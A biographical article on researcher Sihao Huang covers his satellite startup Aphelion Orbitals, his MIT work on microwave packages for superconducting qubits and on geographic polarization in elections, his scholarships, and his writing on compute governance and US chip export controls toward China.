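# Sihao Huang: Training, Research and Work on AI Governance and China Policy

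## Career in outline, and early work on satellites and quantum hardware

Sihao Huang is a researcher on AI governance and on technology policy towards China. As a teenager he ran a small satellite company. He then took a degree in physics and electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he worked on quantum computing hardware before turning to political science. In 2024 he was a doctoral student at Oxford and a fellow at RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation that does much work for the government. A bioinformatician of the same name, associated with the University of Chicago and the New York Genome Center, is a different person.

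| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Aphelion Orbitals, a satellite and launch company, begins; Huang is chief executive by July 2017 |
| Until 2022 | Bachelor's degree at MIT in physics and electrical engineering, with a minor in political science |
| 2021–22 | Final undergraduate year, at Oxford |
| 2022–23 | Schwarzman Scholar at Tsinghua University, Beijing |
| 2023 | Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to do graduate study in Britain |
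| By March 2024 | DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in politics and international relations |
| 2024 | Technology and security policy fellow at RAND |
| Undated | DPhil affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the latest post on record |

MIT ESP's *ESP Biography*, a page for an MIT programme in which students teach school pupils, gives 2022 as the graduation year and places the senior year at Oxford. The Beijing dates and the RAND title come from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Huang for its podcast in 2024. The start of the DPhil is less certain. Marshall Scholarship's *Sihao Huang*, written during the Beijing year, describes the doctorate as a hope. By March 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) listed Huang, one of its eight authors, under Oxford's politics department, so he probably started in autumn 2023. The last row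 comes from Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sihao Huang*, the staff page of an Oxford research group on AI policy. The page is undated, so it doesn't show whether he still holds the post.

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. Much work in the field concerns compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Heim and colleagues, for example, argue that companies providing compute should have their own legal obligations, because regulators need a way to check that AI developers comply with the rules.

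Export controls here are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, they are meant to maintain US leadership in semiconductors. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) recounts that the Biden administration tightened the rules repeatedly and finally proposed requiring licenses for AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies, a rule that the Trump administration rescinded.

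### Aphelion Orbitals

According to Campbell's *From modeling quantum devices to political systems*, a profile MIT News published in early 2022, Huang taught himself electronics and programming as a boy and, at 14 and newly arrived in the United States, set out to put something into space. This led to his first venture, Aphelion Orbitals, which he co-founded and led.

Aphelion planned to launch CubeSats, the smallest class of commercial satellite. A CubeSat is built from standard units, each a 10-centimetre cube with a mass of 1.33 kilograms, so a six-unit or "6U" satellite is about 8 kilograms. CubeSats usually travel as secondary cargo on large rockets, so their operators don't choose the schedule or the orbit. The company's press release, which SpaceRef carried as *Aphelion Orbitals Secures Seed Funding, Announces Plans to Revolutionize Low-Cost Space Access*, described a dedicated launcher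 called Feynman for payloads of up to 6U, with a total mass to orbit under 20 kilograms. Aphelion would also supply the satellite "bus", meaning the frame and working systems around the payload, so that customers only had to bring an instrument and plug it in.

That gave the company two businesses, rockets and spacecraft parts. Kulu's *Aphelion Orbitals*, an entry in a database of nanosatellite companies, lists on-board computers, electrical power systems and laser communications. The Marshall profile also describes the company as building avionics (the electronics that run a spacecraft) and propulsion systems. The rocket plans grew. satsearch's *Aphelion Orbitals, Inc*, a supplier listing last updated in 2020, includes a suborbital rocket named Trailblazer and an orbital launcher named Helios, able to carry up to 14 kilograms, at prices from $750,000 a launch. With a full load, that comes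 to roughly $54,000 a kilogram.

In July 2017 the trade magazine Via Satellite reported, in *Startup Aphelion Orbitals Secures $500,000 in Seed Funding* (2017), that a group of angel investors had put half a million dollars into the company. That was less than the later list price of a single Helios flight. Huang, whom the magazine named as chief executive, said the company would use the money to finish the CubeSat products and develop the propulsion system. Aphelion then had offices in New York and in Titusville, Florida, and a research facility in Union City, New Jersey. It expected to bring services to market within a year.

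It is less clear how far Aphelion Orbitals got. The Via Satellite report included a photograph of a CubeSat development unit under test, so some of the spacecraft hardware existed. Neither the supplier listing nor the database mentions a launch, and Kulu now marks the company as inactive. Searches for it also turn up Aphelion Aerospace, a propulsion company that Inknowvation, a directory of technology firms, dates to early 2019. Gust's *Aphelion Aerospace* lists Matthew Travis, chief operating officer of Aphelion Orbitals in 2017, as the later company's chief technology officer. Huang's own profiles connect him only with the earlier company.

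His job there involved recruiting and persuading as much as engineering. Campbell describes him hiring engineers from aerospace companies to design modular launch vehicles and propulsion systems. Campbell also says that, at 17, he met officials from the US Department of Defense and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Contact with the FAA is unsurprising for a rocket company, since it licenses commercial launches from the United States. The 2017 coverage does not mention the meetings, so the profile is the only evidence for them.

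The profile also gives two figures for how long Huang ran the company. According to its opening, he started and ran it for two years before arriving at MIT; according to the next paragraph, he ran it for three. Kulu dates the founding to 2016. If Huang graduated in 2022 after the usual four years, he would have arrived at MIT in 2018, which fits the shorter figure. The extra year might include time he spent running the company as a student, or work he did before its formal founding. Nothing in the 2017 reports shows which explanation, if either, is correct.

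Huang told Campbell that he left to study because he had found the people and the business harder than the engineering. He said he "needed to grow more as a person" before he could grow the company.

### A package for superconducting qubits

At MIT, Huang joined a group working on quantum processors. The main product of that period was *Microwave Package Design for Superconducting Quantum Processors* (Huang, Lienhard and colleagues, 2020), a paper on how to design the metal enclosure, or package, that holds a quantum chip.

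A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, is a physical system with two energy levels. Unlike an ordinary bit, which is either 0 or 1, it can also be in a combination of both levels. The qubits in this work are transmons, tiny superconducting circuits on a silicon chip. Superconducting qubits like these generally pass between their two levels at a microwave frequency between 2 and 10 gigahertz (GHz). A refrigerator keeps the chip near a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, so heat hardly ever pushes a qubit up to its higher level. Energy then flows almost entirely out of the qubit, and the typical time it takes to escape is the qubit's lifetime, written T₁. When the paper appeared, good superconducting qubits kept their quantum state for around 100 microseconds, long enough for a few thousand operations at best, since each takes a few tens of nanoseconds.

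The package has to block stray radiation, bring in the control signals and carry away heat. It is also the qubit's closest neighbour, and the qubit's electric field reaches its walls. There the field drives small currents in ordinary metal, which turn energy into heat, and it loses more to defects in the thin oxide on the surface. The hollow space inside matters too. Like the air in a bottle, it resonates at particular frequencies, and a qubit can leak energy into a resonance even when the two are some way apart in frequency. The total loss is a sum over all these channels:

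1/T₁ = 2πν × (p₁/Q₁ + p₂/Q₂ + …)

Here ν is the qubit's frequency, p is the share of the qubit's interaction that goes to a given channel, and Q measures how little energy that channel dissipates. A designer can therefore make a channel less lossy or keep the qubit's field away from it, and Huang and colleagues did both.

Copper conducts heat well at these temperatures but has a slight resistive loss. Aluminium becomes superconducting, which nearly eliminates that loss, but then it conducts heat poorly. They therefore chose a copper body, with a film of aluminium designed to be 500 nanometres thick on the surface of the lid's central cavity, and suspended the chip with at least 3 millimetres of empty space above and below it. In simulations of a qubit at the corner of the chip, where the walls do the most harm, bare copper alone would limit the qubit's lifetime to 20 milliseconds and gold-plated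 copper to 6 milliseconds. The aluminium film raised the limit to 5.8 seconds, high enough that the material of the box hardly mattered.

The signal lines posed a different problem, because a pulse meant for one qubit can leak into a neighbouring qubit's line and disturb that qubit. The package has 24 ports, and a small three-layer circuit board carries the lines from them to the chip. The team buried each line between two grounded copper layers and put rows of metal-lined holes along its sides. These rows block microwaves much as a solid metal wall would, as long as the holes are no more than about a twentieth of a wavelength apart. Measured leakage between adjacent lines on the board stayed below −40 decibels, or one ten-thousandth of the power, at frequencies up to 10 GHz.

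The hair-thin aluminium wires that join the board to the chip were also a problem. A single wire 1 millimetre long has an impedance (its opposition to an alternating signal) of about 223 ohms, compared with about 50 for the rest of the line, and this mismatch reflects about 40 per cent of the signal's power. Using shorter wires or several in parallel reduces the mismatch, but it takes about five parallel wires to reach 50 ohms because neighbouring wires interfere with one another. Extra grounding wires between the signal wires reduce the leakage there.

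The resonant frequencies fall as the cavity or chip gets larger. A square silicon chip 5 millimetres across has its first resonance at 12.4 GHz, safely above the qubit frequencies, but at 10 millimetres the resonance drops to 6.2 GHz, within the qubits' range. Reshaping the larger chip into a 20 by 5 millimetre strip of the same area raises it to 9 GHz. This helps because the rate at which a qubit loses energy to a resonance far from its own frequency falls with the square of the gap between them.

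To find out which resonances remained, the team first sent signals across the empty package and saw peaks near 11 and 18 GHz, as their simulations had predicted. This test could not show how strongly a resonance affected a real qubit, so they also used transmons as sensors. They swept a microwave tone from 2 to 20 GHz and watched for shifts in the qubit's frequency, which occur when the tone excites a resonance. They found four resonances, all between 11.6 and 17.2 GHz.

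The abstract's figure for the qubit lifetimes the package can support, "exceeding 350 µs", is a limit estimated from this survey, not a measured lifetime. Huang and colleagues used the measured strength and width of each resonance to calculate how long a qubit would last if that resonance were its only source of loss: 2.77, 1.48, 0.73 and 5.08 milliseconds. Together, the four resonances would limit the lifetime to 384 microseconds, and losses in the materials barely change that result. The qubits they tested reached about 120 microseconds, on a simple chip that needed only two ports.

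Loss rates add, so the package can shorten a qubit's lifetime even when other losses set a tighter limit. Suppose, in round numbers, that the package alone would allow 350 microseconds and everything else together would allow 100. The combined rate is 1/350 + 1/100, or about 0.0129 per microsecond, so the qubit lasts about 78 microseconds. The package shortens the lifetime by more than a fifth, although its own limit is 3.5 times as long as the limit from everything else.

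The same calculation suggests that the package mattered more in the experiment than the paper implies. One test qubit averaged 121 microseconds over 12 hours. If the 384-microsecond estimate holds for that qubit, the package caused nearly a third of its energy loss, and without it the qubit would have averaged just under 180 microseconds. Huang and colleagues write that the package "does not limit" the qubits they measured, which is fair if they mean other losses were larger. They also expected the problem to grow as qubits improved, so they called for better packages.

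The paper lists Huang first among its thirteen authors but marks him and Benjamin Lienhard, then in MIT's electrical engineering department, as equal contributors. The US Army's research office and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, partly funded the laboratory project.

The American Physical Society's meeting programmes list Huang as presenter of the design principles in March 2020 (Huang, Lienhard and Kannan, *Principles of Microwave Package Design for Superconducting Quantum Processors*, 2020) and again a year later (Huang and Lienhard, *Design and Characterization of Microwave Packages for Superconducting Qubits*, 2021). PRX Quantum published the final paper, Huang, Lienhard and colleagues (2021), under its original title. By then Huang was within about a year of graduating. He moved from quantum processors to the statistical physics of elections, according to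 Schwarzman College's *Sihao Huang* (2022).

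## From physics to politics: MIT, Beijing and Oxford

Huang's move from quantum processors to elections had some continuity through complexity science, which broadly studies how the behaviour of a whole arises from many interacting parts, such as atoms or voters. In November 2020, the same year the quantum hardware paper first appeared, he helped teach a weekend class for school pupils that connected spreading fires in the video game Minecraft with social movements, disease and quantum complexity. MIT ESP lists the subject of the class as complexity theory.

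He applied this approach to politics in a paper with Alexander Siegenfeld, a fellow member of MIT's physics department and of the Center for Constructive Communication at the MIT Media Lab, and Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University. *How Democracies Polarize* (Huang, Siegenfeld and Gelman, 2022) examines how the geography of political opinion affects a country that holds elections at several levels. James Madison, one of the framers of the American constitution, argued for federal government in 1787 on the grounds that a well-constructed union would tend to "break and control the violence of faction". Huang and his co-authors argue that this protection depends on where people who disagree with one another live, and on whether local politics stays local.

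### Disagreement at several scales

Suppose a country has two towns with two voters each. Two voters hold an opinion scored −1 and two hold +1. If each town has one of each, both towns are divided, but their average opinions are identical, so they can send similar moderates to the national legislature. If like-minded voters live together, the voters within each town agree and the whole disagreement moves to the legislature. The variance of opinion across the country, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, is 1 in both cases.

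Huang and colleagues extend this to any number of levels by applying a standard result in probability, the law of total variance, again and again:

Var(z) = E[Var(z | W₁)] + E[Var(E[z | W₁] | W₂)] + … + Var(E[z | W_N])

Here z is the opinion of a voter picked at random, E means an average, W₁ is the smallest region the voter lives in, W₂ the next larger one, and so on up to W_N. If the smallest regions are towns, the first term is the disagreement among people in the same town. The second is the disagreement between the average opinions of towns in the same county, and the last is the disagreement between the largest regions. A town government has to settle only the first kind of disagreement, while a national government has to settle all of them. Electing moderates doesn't avoid this problem, because the variance among legislators plus the variance between legislators and their constituents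 is never less than the variance of the whole electorate. A legislature whose members agree may therefore be further from its voters.

Physicists studying a vast number of interacting particles often use a mean-field theory, which replaces the separate influence of each neighbour with an average. This works if departures from the average are roughly independent, because they then cancel out. Huang and his co-authors treat a government as the political equivalent, since it has to choose one policy that works on average for everyone. Where opinions cluster geographically, the departures don't cancel out, and a single policy fits whole regions badly.

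To measure the clustering, they used coarse-graining, another technique from physics, in which small units are merged into larger and larger blocks to see which differences remain. They applied it to the 2016 and 2020 presidential results by precinct, the small districts in which Americans vote. When they merged precincts at random, the variance between blocks fell roughly in proportion to the number of precincts in each block, as it should for independent units. When they merged neighbouring precincts, it fell much more slowly, so the clustering persists over long distances.

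They also used county results from 1912 to 2020 to study a longer period. About 95 per cent of the variance in presidential votes lies within counties. The remaining 5 per cent, between counties, matters more than it sounds, because in an evenly split country it corresponds to county vote shares with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The share within counties began to fall in the mid-1980s, and differences between counties rose sharply after 1990, while the parties in Congress continued to move apart.

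The average winning margin in the Electoral College also fell, from 307 electors in 1916–1984 to 138 in 1988–2020. The paper treats this as a rough sign of polarization between states, but it is weaker evidence because the margin also shrinks when the national vote is close, even if the states are no further apart than before.

### Social ties and unstable elections

The paper models an election as any rule that turns every voter's opinion into the opinion of the winner, so parties, primaries and the Electoral College are all part of the rule. Such a rule can fail in two ways. An election is unstable if a tiny change in voters' opinions makes the winner's opinion jump. It has negative representation if a shift to the left by some voters moves the outcome to the right, as might happen when progressives give up on both main candidates and stay at home. Every unstable election contains some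 negative representation.

Both concepts come from a 2020 *Nature Physics* paper by Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam, who studied US presidential elections from 1944 to 2012 and found a phase transition from stability to instability around 1970. In physics, a phase transition is a change like water freezing, where a slight drop in temperature changes the state of the whole.

Huang and colleagues add neighbours to this picture. Each voter i has a fixed opinion xᵢ but votes according to a weighted average of that opinion and other people's:

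x′ᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ xⱼ

Tᵢⱼ is the weight that voter i gives to person j, and each voter's weights add up to 1. The model represents deliberation as voters taking into account what the people around them want, without changing their own minds.

What this does to an election depends on who knows whom. Imagine two camps of equal variance σ², centred on opinions μ_A and μ_B. The paper measures their polarization as

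J = (μ_A − μ_B)² / 4(σ² + a²)

where a is a constant that sets the scale. A high J means that the camps are far apart compared with their width, so few voters are in the middle. In one class of models the election becomes unstable once J passes 1. Ties across the whole electorate draw the camps together and lower J. If people have ties only within their own camp, each camp becomes narrower but stays where it was, and J rises.

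Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Take a state in which half the counties belong to a camp centred on −1 and half to a camp centred on +1, with σ² = 0.8 and a² = 0.4. The paper's formulas then give these values for a statewide election:

| Weight voters give to other people | J |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83 |
| 0.5 to people across the state | 0.42 |
| 0.5 to people in their own county | 1.67 |
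| 0.2 to their own county, 0.3 across the state | 0.82 |

If every county had the same mix of the two camps, J would be 0.42 in each of the last three rows. Strong local ties are therefore harmless to state politics in a well-mixed state, but in a segregated one they can make a statewide election unstable, even while they make elections within each county more stable.

People also disagree about more than one issue. In a two-candidate race, voters choose along a line between the candidates' positions, which the paper calls the election axis. The paper argues that parties tend to line up along the direction where voters differ most, and that elections influence one another, because a presidential campaign draws attention to its own issues and candidates for lower offices belong to the same parties. The stronger the national influence, the more the local axes turn towards the national one.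 Congress, whose members are elected in those local races, then divides along a single line.

The claim that this makes polarization worse rests on a short geometric argument. If all voters are the same distance r from the centre of opinion and disagree about only one issue, the variance along the election axis is r². If they instead disagree evenly over n independent issues, the variance is r²/n, so with four issues it is a quarter as large. This division by n is, in effect, Madison's protection against faction, and a country loses it as national politics absorbs local politics.

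For evidence, the paper compares two ratios that fell over the same period. One is turnout in primaries for governor relative to turnout in presidential primaries, a measure of how much local politics matters to voters. The other is the variation in congressional voting records on a second dimension relative to that on the main liberal–conservative one.

The geometry depends on what one holds fixed. The political scientist Jonathan Rodden, whom Huang and his coauthors thank for conversations, had reached an apparently opposite result, that extra issues make hostility between parties worse. They explain in a footnote that Rodden's model fixes the polarization between the parties along their shared axis, while theirs fixes how extreme each voter is overall, so a new issue dilutes the old ones. Neither assumption is obviously right for a real country where a new issue arises.

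They conclude that where opinions about a policy cluster geographically, governments should devolve it to lower levels. They acknowledge that their model of social ties is simplified and that nobody can observe instability directly, since that would require rerunning an election with slightly different voters. They offer the paper as a set of frameworks "rather than definitive answers".

That seems right. The trends in the historical data coincide, but the paper doesn't test whether devolving a policy calms national elections. The variance measure also treats all disagreement alike, whether it is over school budgets or a minority's rights. A national rule on those rights may be worth having even if many districts dislike it.

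### China and the two scholarships

Huang was turning towards China while he worked on elections. MIT Physics' *Six MIT students named 2023 Schwarzman Scholars*, written during his final undergraduate year, describes him as researching Chinese foreign policy, and his Marshall Scholarship profile places that work at MIT's Center for International Studies. He had also helped start the MIT Political Review, the university's first undergraduate politics journal. Schwarzman College calls him its founder, while MIT Physics calls him a co-founder, which is the safer description because it is more specific. None of these profiles gives a founding date, but the journal was founded before he left for Beijing in August 2022.

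During his undergraduate year at Oxford, he worked on social movements and on questions about AI and surveillance tools, according to the Marshall Scholarship. This work is the earliest documented sign of his interest in the politics of AI. In July 2022 he taught another class for school pupils, on what happens when large numbers of intelligent agents interact. According to MIT ESP, the course introduced reinforcement learning, in which a computer learns by trial and reward, and used it alongside game theory to think about markets and international relations.

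Huang went to Tsinghua University in Beijing on a Schwarzman Scholarship for a one-year master's degree in global affairs. According to MIT News, the programme is fully funded and includes mentoring and internships as well as coursework. MIT Physics reports that the programme chose 151 people that year from nearly 3,000 applicants.

Sources give Huang's Schwarzman Scholars year as either 2022, when he entered, or 2023, when the course ended. MIT's headline calls the winners "2023 Schwarzman Scholars", but the article refers to 2022–23 scholarships and a start in August. The Chinese version of his Schwarzman College profile also places him in the 2022 entry cohort.

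In Beijing he studied Chinese political decision-making and industrial policy, or how a government tries to build up chosen industries. His profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the subject more narrowly as semiconductors. In a 2024 interview, he still drew on complexity science to explain how Chinese industrial policy works.

During that year, in December 2022, the British Government (2022) named Huang as one of 40 winners of the Marshall Scholarship, from 951 applications. The British state pays most of the cost, and British universities contribute. Winners can study almost any subject at any university in the United Kingdom for up to three years. MIT's *Marshall Scholars* lists Huang as one of two winners from the university in the 2023 class. That class was due to start in September 2023, which supports autumn 2023 as the start of his doctorate.

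### The doctorate and the AI Governance Initiative

Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations lists Huang as a current student on the DPhil in Politics and a member of St Antony's College. It gives no supervisor or thesis title, so the exact subject of the doctorate is not on public record. The page has a 2026 copyright notice, but websites often update these automatically, so it is only modest evidence that he was still enrolled that year. If he received Marshall funding for three uninterrupted years from September 2023, it ended in the autumn of 2026.

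His other Oxford post is with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), the initiative combines policy analysis with machine learning expertise, and helps governments and other bodies develop regulation and international standards for the most advanced AI systems. Its leaders are Robert Trager, who specialises in international relations, and Michael Osborne, who works on machine learning. The initiative also trains graduates for careers in government and industry, and some of its affiliates hold senior posts at the EU's AI Office and the British government's AI institute. Part of its work is close to Huang's interests. The initiative's *International AI Governance* names the prevention of war as a main theme and competition between states as one of the chief obstacles to cooperation.

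The Initiative lists Huang as a "DPhil Affiliate" but has not published a definition of the term. MATS's *Benjamin Bucknall*, a profile from a research training programme, describes an Oxford doctoral student in engineering science who is also an affiliate. The title therefore probably means that a student takes part in the Initiative's research while studying for a degree in an ordinary university department.

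One paper, *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, documents Huang's work with the group. The Initiative lists it among its own publications, with a date of 13 March 2024. Trager and Osborne gave the Initiative as one of their affiliations, but Huang did not. Other co-authors came from Oxford's engineering department and from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a separate research organisation, but the paper does not connect Huang with either. It lists its eight authors roughly in order of contribution, largest first, and Huang is fourth. He is also one of seven marked as primary authors.

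The paper proposes giving compute providers legal obligations like those of banks and airlines. A bank has to know who its customers are, keep records and stop suspicious payments. Heim and colleagues want large compute providers to do similar things with AI developers, and to protect models against theft. In serious cases, a provider would refuse service to a developer that broke the rules.

The scheme needs providers to recognise an AI training run without reading a customer's code or data, which Heim and his co-authors think is feasible. Providers already have billing records and basic data on hardware use. These are probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model, and to work out how much compute a job used. They are not enough to show what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Checking that without exposing trade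 secrets would need further research, and developers might learn to disguise their training runs.

The paper's case study was a 2023 US executive order under which the government had begun to require providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The paper proposed extending the record keeping to American customers at the frontier of AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

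Many leading AI companies own their data centres or have close partnerships with the firms that do, which is a difficulty whichever order is in force. Heim and his co-authors say that a company should not escape the rules by classing its computing as internal. That would close the loophole, but a provider would still be reporting on its parent company or most important partner, so regulators would have to check the providers too. They would also need other countries to adopt similar rules, or developers could move their training runs to places with weaker oversight.

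## Chip policy, RAND and the record of US government work

Five months before the cloud computing paper appeared, Huang wrote about export controls, a blunter way to govern compute. *China goes on the offensive in the chip war* (Huang and Drexel, 2023) examined the first year of the US controls and China's response. Co-author Bill Drexel worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Foreign Affairs (2023), an American magazine on international relations, published the article on 11 October.

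### The argument about advanced chips

The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022, two months after the president signed the CHIPS and Science Act. Together, the two measures were meant to boost chipmaking in the United States while denying China a small group of very advanced chips. These chips run supercomputers and AI systems, and China would have used them in its economy, weapons and surveillance. The plan seemed feasible because much of the supply chain for such chips is in countries friendly to the United States. The administration called this approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on only a few technologies.

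The rules stopped China from buying the most advanced AI and supercomputing chips. They also restricted sales of the equipment and materials needed to make chips more advanced than the 16-nanometre process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. A smaller number roughly means denser circuits and a more powerful chip. Sixteen nanometres was the cutting edge in 2014, so the rules would have held Chinese factories about eight years behind.

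In August 2023, while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor. Huang and Drexel thought this showed faster progress than expected, especially in design. The 7-nanometre process itself did not surprise them, because SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had been making similar chips since 2022. Nobody yet knew whether SMIC could make them at a competitive cost. Further advances are much harder, because getting below 5 nanometres requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon using light of a far shorter wavelength than older machines use. Huang and Drexel did not expect China to master it for some time.

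Huang and Drexel did expect Chinese companies to keep trying. Huawei was acquiring Taiwanese chipmaking expertise through a discreet network of affiliated firms, and the memory chipmaker YMTC was making progress with domestic equipment. China's main semiconductor investment fund, the "Big Fund", had raised $19 billion in its first round and $27 billion in its second, and wanted $40 billion for its third. People in the state's chip funds had been punished for graft and waste during an anticorruption drive in 2021 and 2022, but the government then expanded the Big Fund and gave it a clearer purpose. Huang and Drexel took this as a sign that Chinese officials were learning from their mistakes, and pointed out that a wasteful programme can still succeed.

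Huang and Drexel wanted the United States to keep and continue repairing its controls on advanced chips. They wanted the Commerce Department to watch for loopholes, and the United States and its allies to secure the components for EUV and other advanced lithography machines. Within these narrow areas, they would rather restrict too much than too little.

They also wanted to reduce China's reasons for making such chips itself. If American companies could build chips with mechanisms that blocked dangerous uses, the United States could sell them to China for legitimate purposes and keep its leverage over supply. The idea is attractive, but the article does not explain how a chip would recognise a prohibited use. Heim and colleagues later faced a similar problem with cloud providers. Chinese buyers would also have good reason to distrust a chip with an American control inside it, much as Huang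 and Drexel worry about Chinese components in American devices.

### Legacy chips and chip design

Legacy chips are made with older manufacturing processes, but they are in almost everything, including power grids, weapons and factory equipment. They even include some state-of-the-art products, such as the microwave circuits used in 5G networks. Chinese companies had an enormous home market for these chips and didn't need to overcome a foreign blockade to make them. Huang and Drexel compare this with China's rise in solar panels and electric vehicles, where market demand drove much of the growth, and contrast it with the state-led attempt to catch up in advanced chips.

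Costs favoured China too. SMIC had a full order book, and its new factories used 12-inch silicon wafers, while 8-inch wafers were still common in the United States. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area, so it yields more than twice as many chips of the same size. The factories were also buying more Chinese-made equipment, which was cheaper.

Huang and Drexel feared that US dependence on Chinese legacy chips could one day let China cut off parts for essential systems such as energy infrastructure, or use hidden access in the chips to spy on or even control connected devices. Shortages of legacy chips had already hurt carmakers during the pandemic. In 2022 Chinese companies had more than three-quarters of the world market for the legacy chips that connect smart devices.

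Huang and Drexel nevertheless opposed extending the export controls to legacy chips. They argued that the market is too complex and has no clear chokepoint, a step in production that only a few friendly suppliers can perform. They also expected controls to create distrust, reduce US leverage over time and give Chinese companies more reason to push ahead. They wanted Washington to secure other suppliers in critical areas, with India and Mexico as likely partners. Under their proposal, the Federal Communications Commission would check foreign components for backdoors, and a working group at the Department of Homeland Security would look for critical dependencies.

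Later writing supports their forecast. Jamestown Foundation's *Encircling the West* describes China as gaining ground in legacy chips and discusses a February 2025 article by the Peking University scholar He Pengyu, who regards these chips as strategic assets. According to the foundation, Chinese experts have concluded from Japan's past mistakes that the industry should stay close to market demand, which is the kind of growth Huang and Drexel described.

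Their remedy is easier to dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War* shares their concern about leverage but calls for trade measures to keep Chinese legacy chips out of the United States. It warns that Chinese dominance in these chips would encourage economic coercion and even a war over Taiwan. If Chinese chips are cheaper, American manufacturers will probably keep buying them even when a factory in India or Mexico offers an alternative, and Huang and Drexel propose no tariff or purchasing rule to change that. But a complete ban would be expensive, and hard to enforce on chips that arrive inside finished goods. A rule limited to infrastructure and defence equipment would be closer to their aim of avoiding dependence where it is dangerous.

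The US lead in chip design was so large that the CHIPS Act gave the subject little attention, which Huang and Drexel thought complacent. China buys more semiconductors than any other country, so its design companies are close to their customers, and they have a growing supply of cheaper engineers. Uncertainty about sanctions had also led Chinese buyers to order from domestic startups they would previously have avoided. Huang and Drexel thought Huawei could soon match the American company Qualcomm in design, although it still relied on Western software and intellectual property.

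Here they recommended public investment and closer cooperation among American companies. Their example was the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched in 2018 to reinvent chip design with automated tools. They also wanted companies to develop shared standards and software around American designs. Leaving such a platform becomes more expensive for a customer as more products depend on it.

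### Do the controls help China's chipmakers?

Dohmen, Feldgoise and Kupchan warned in *The Limits of the China Chip Ban*, published in Foreign Affairs, that the controls may spur China's own semiconductor industry, which would reduce US leverage and increase tension. CSIS likewise describes an all-out Chinese effort to end dependence on foreign chips. It still thinks keeping the most advanced technology from China makes sense for national security, but it doesn't think restrictions alone are enough.

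A Chinese company that can buy the best foreign chip or machine has little reason to try an inferior domestic one. Once it can't buy the foreign product, Chinese suppliers gain customers, revenue and practice, while American suppliers lose sales that could have paid for research.

Huang and Drexel's own evidence supports part of this, since they report that fear of sanctions was sending Chinese buyers to local startups. They use the same reasoning to argue against controls on legacy chips, so they need to explain why it doesn't also count against controls on advanced chips.

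Their answer depends on chokepoints. In legacy manufacturing, China already has most of what it needs, so more effort soon produces more chips. At the leading edge, a company with money, engineers and customers still can't print the circuits without an EUV machine. They could add that China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls, since the anticorruption campaign in its chip funds began in 2021. The controls strengthened an existing policy, though nobody can measure by how much.

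That is a good answer for the next few years but a weaker one for the longer term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese factories would reach the leading edge in 20 years without controls and in 12 years with them. With controls, the United States would lose its leverage eight years sooner, but Chinese AI developers would have fewer and worse chips for those 12 years. Whether the controls are worthwhile then depends on how much those 12 years matter. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI to come soon should probably favor the controls, while someone who expects a long commercial contest has much more reason to oppose them. This argument about timing is not in the article, though Huang came closer to it when he defended the controls in his 2024 interview.

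Evidence from after 2023 shows that China was still short of high-quality chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* says that China does not make enough of them and that its best products lag behind foreign ones. It notes that DeepSeek trained the leading model it released in early 2025 on Nvidia chips, and that ByteDance and Alibaba were using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire discusses signs that the controls are working and why Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. McGuire worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, so he is judging the policy of an administration he served.

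This evidence does not settle the objection, because China would still need Nvidia if the controls were working, but also if they had prompted China to start replacing Nvidia's chips and the effort needed another decade. DeepSeek's model is similarly ambiguous, since it shows both dependence on American chips and how much a Chinese company could do despite the controls. War on the Rocks, a national security website, takes a position close to Huang and Drexel's, describing the strategy as effective but fallible and warning that supply chains can reorganise over time until China and its allies have chokepoints of their own.

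The US government has also targeted the chips China makes in its push for self-sufficiency. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, it clarified in May 2025 that nobody, American or foreign, may use, sell, export or finance certain Huawei Ascend AI chips. This could discourage foreign customers, but it is hard to see how Washington would enforce it inside China.

In late 2026, the US government still controls shipments of advanced computing hardware and is extending similar protections to its remote use. CNAS dates a new interim rule on remote access to 16 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that issued the rule, says that data centres outside the restricted countries had made such access increasingly possible. Chip sales are also still in dispute. Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Cited in TIME Article on the Trump-Xi Summit and AI* (2026) reports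 that in May both parties in Congress were worried about possible Nvidia sales to China.

### The RAND fellowship

Huang's fellowship at RAND also dealt with chips: according to 80,000 Hours, he was working on semiconductor policy there by the summer of 2024.

RAND's *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* describes a research post with mentoring from RAND's policy experts, open to people from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. A fellowship typically lasts six months, and RAND can renew it for up to three years. It can be full-time or part-time, so Huang could have combined it with his doctorate. According to another listing, fellows do in-depth, independent research, and the programme is meant to train people who will analyse policy or put it into practice.

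The dates of Huang's RAND fellowship are uncertain. The March 2024 cloud paper lists only Oxford as his affiliation, which may mean that he joined RAND later or that he wrote the paper as a student. If he started between March and July 2024, a standard six-month term would have ended by January 2025, while the longest possible term would run into 2027. The undated profile from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doesn't mention RAND. There is no public record of which questions he worked on at RAND.

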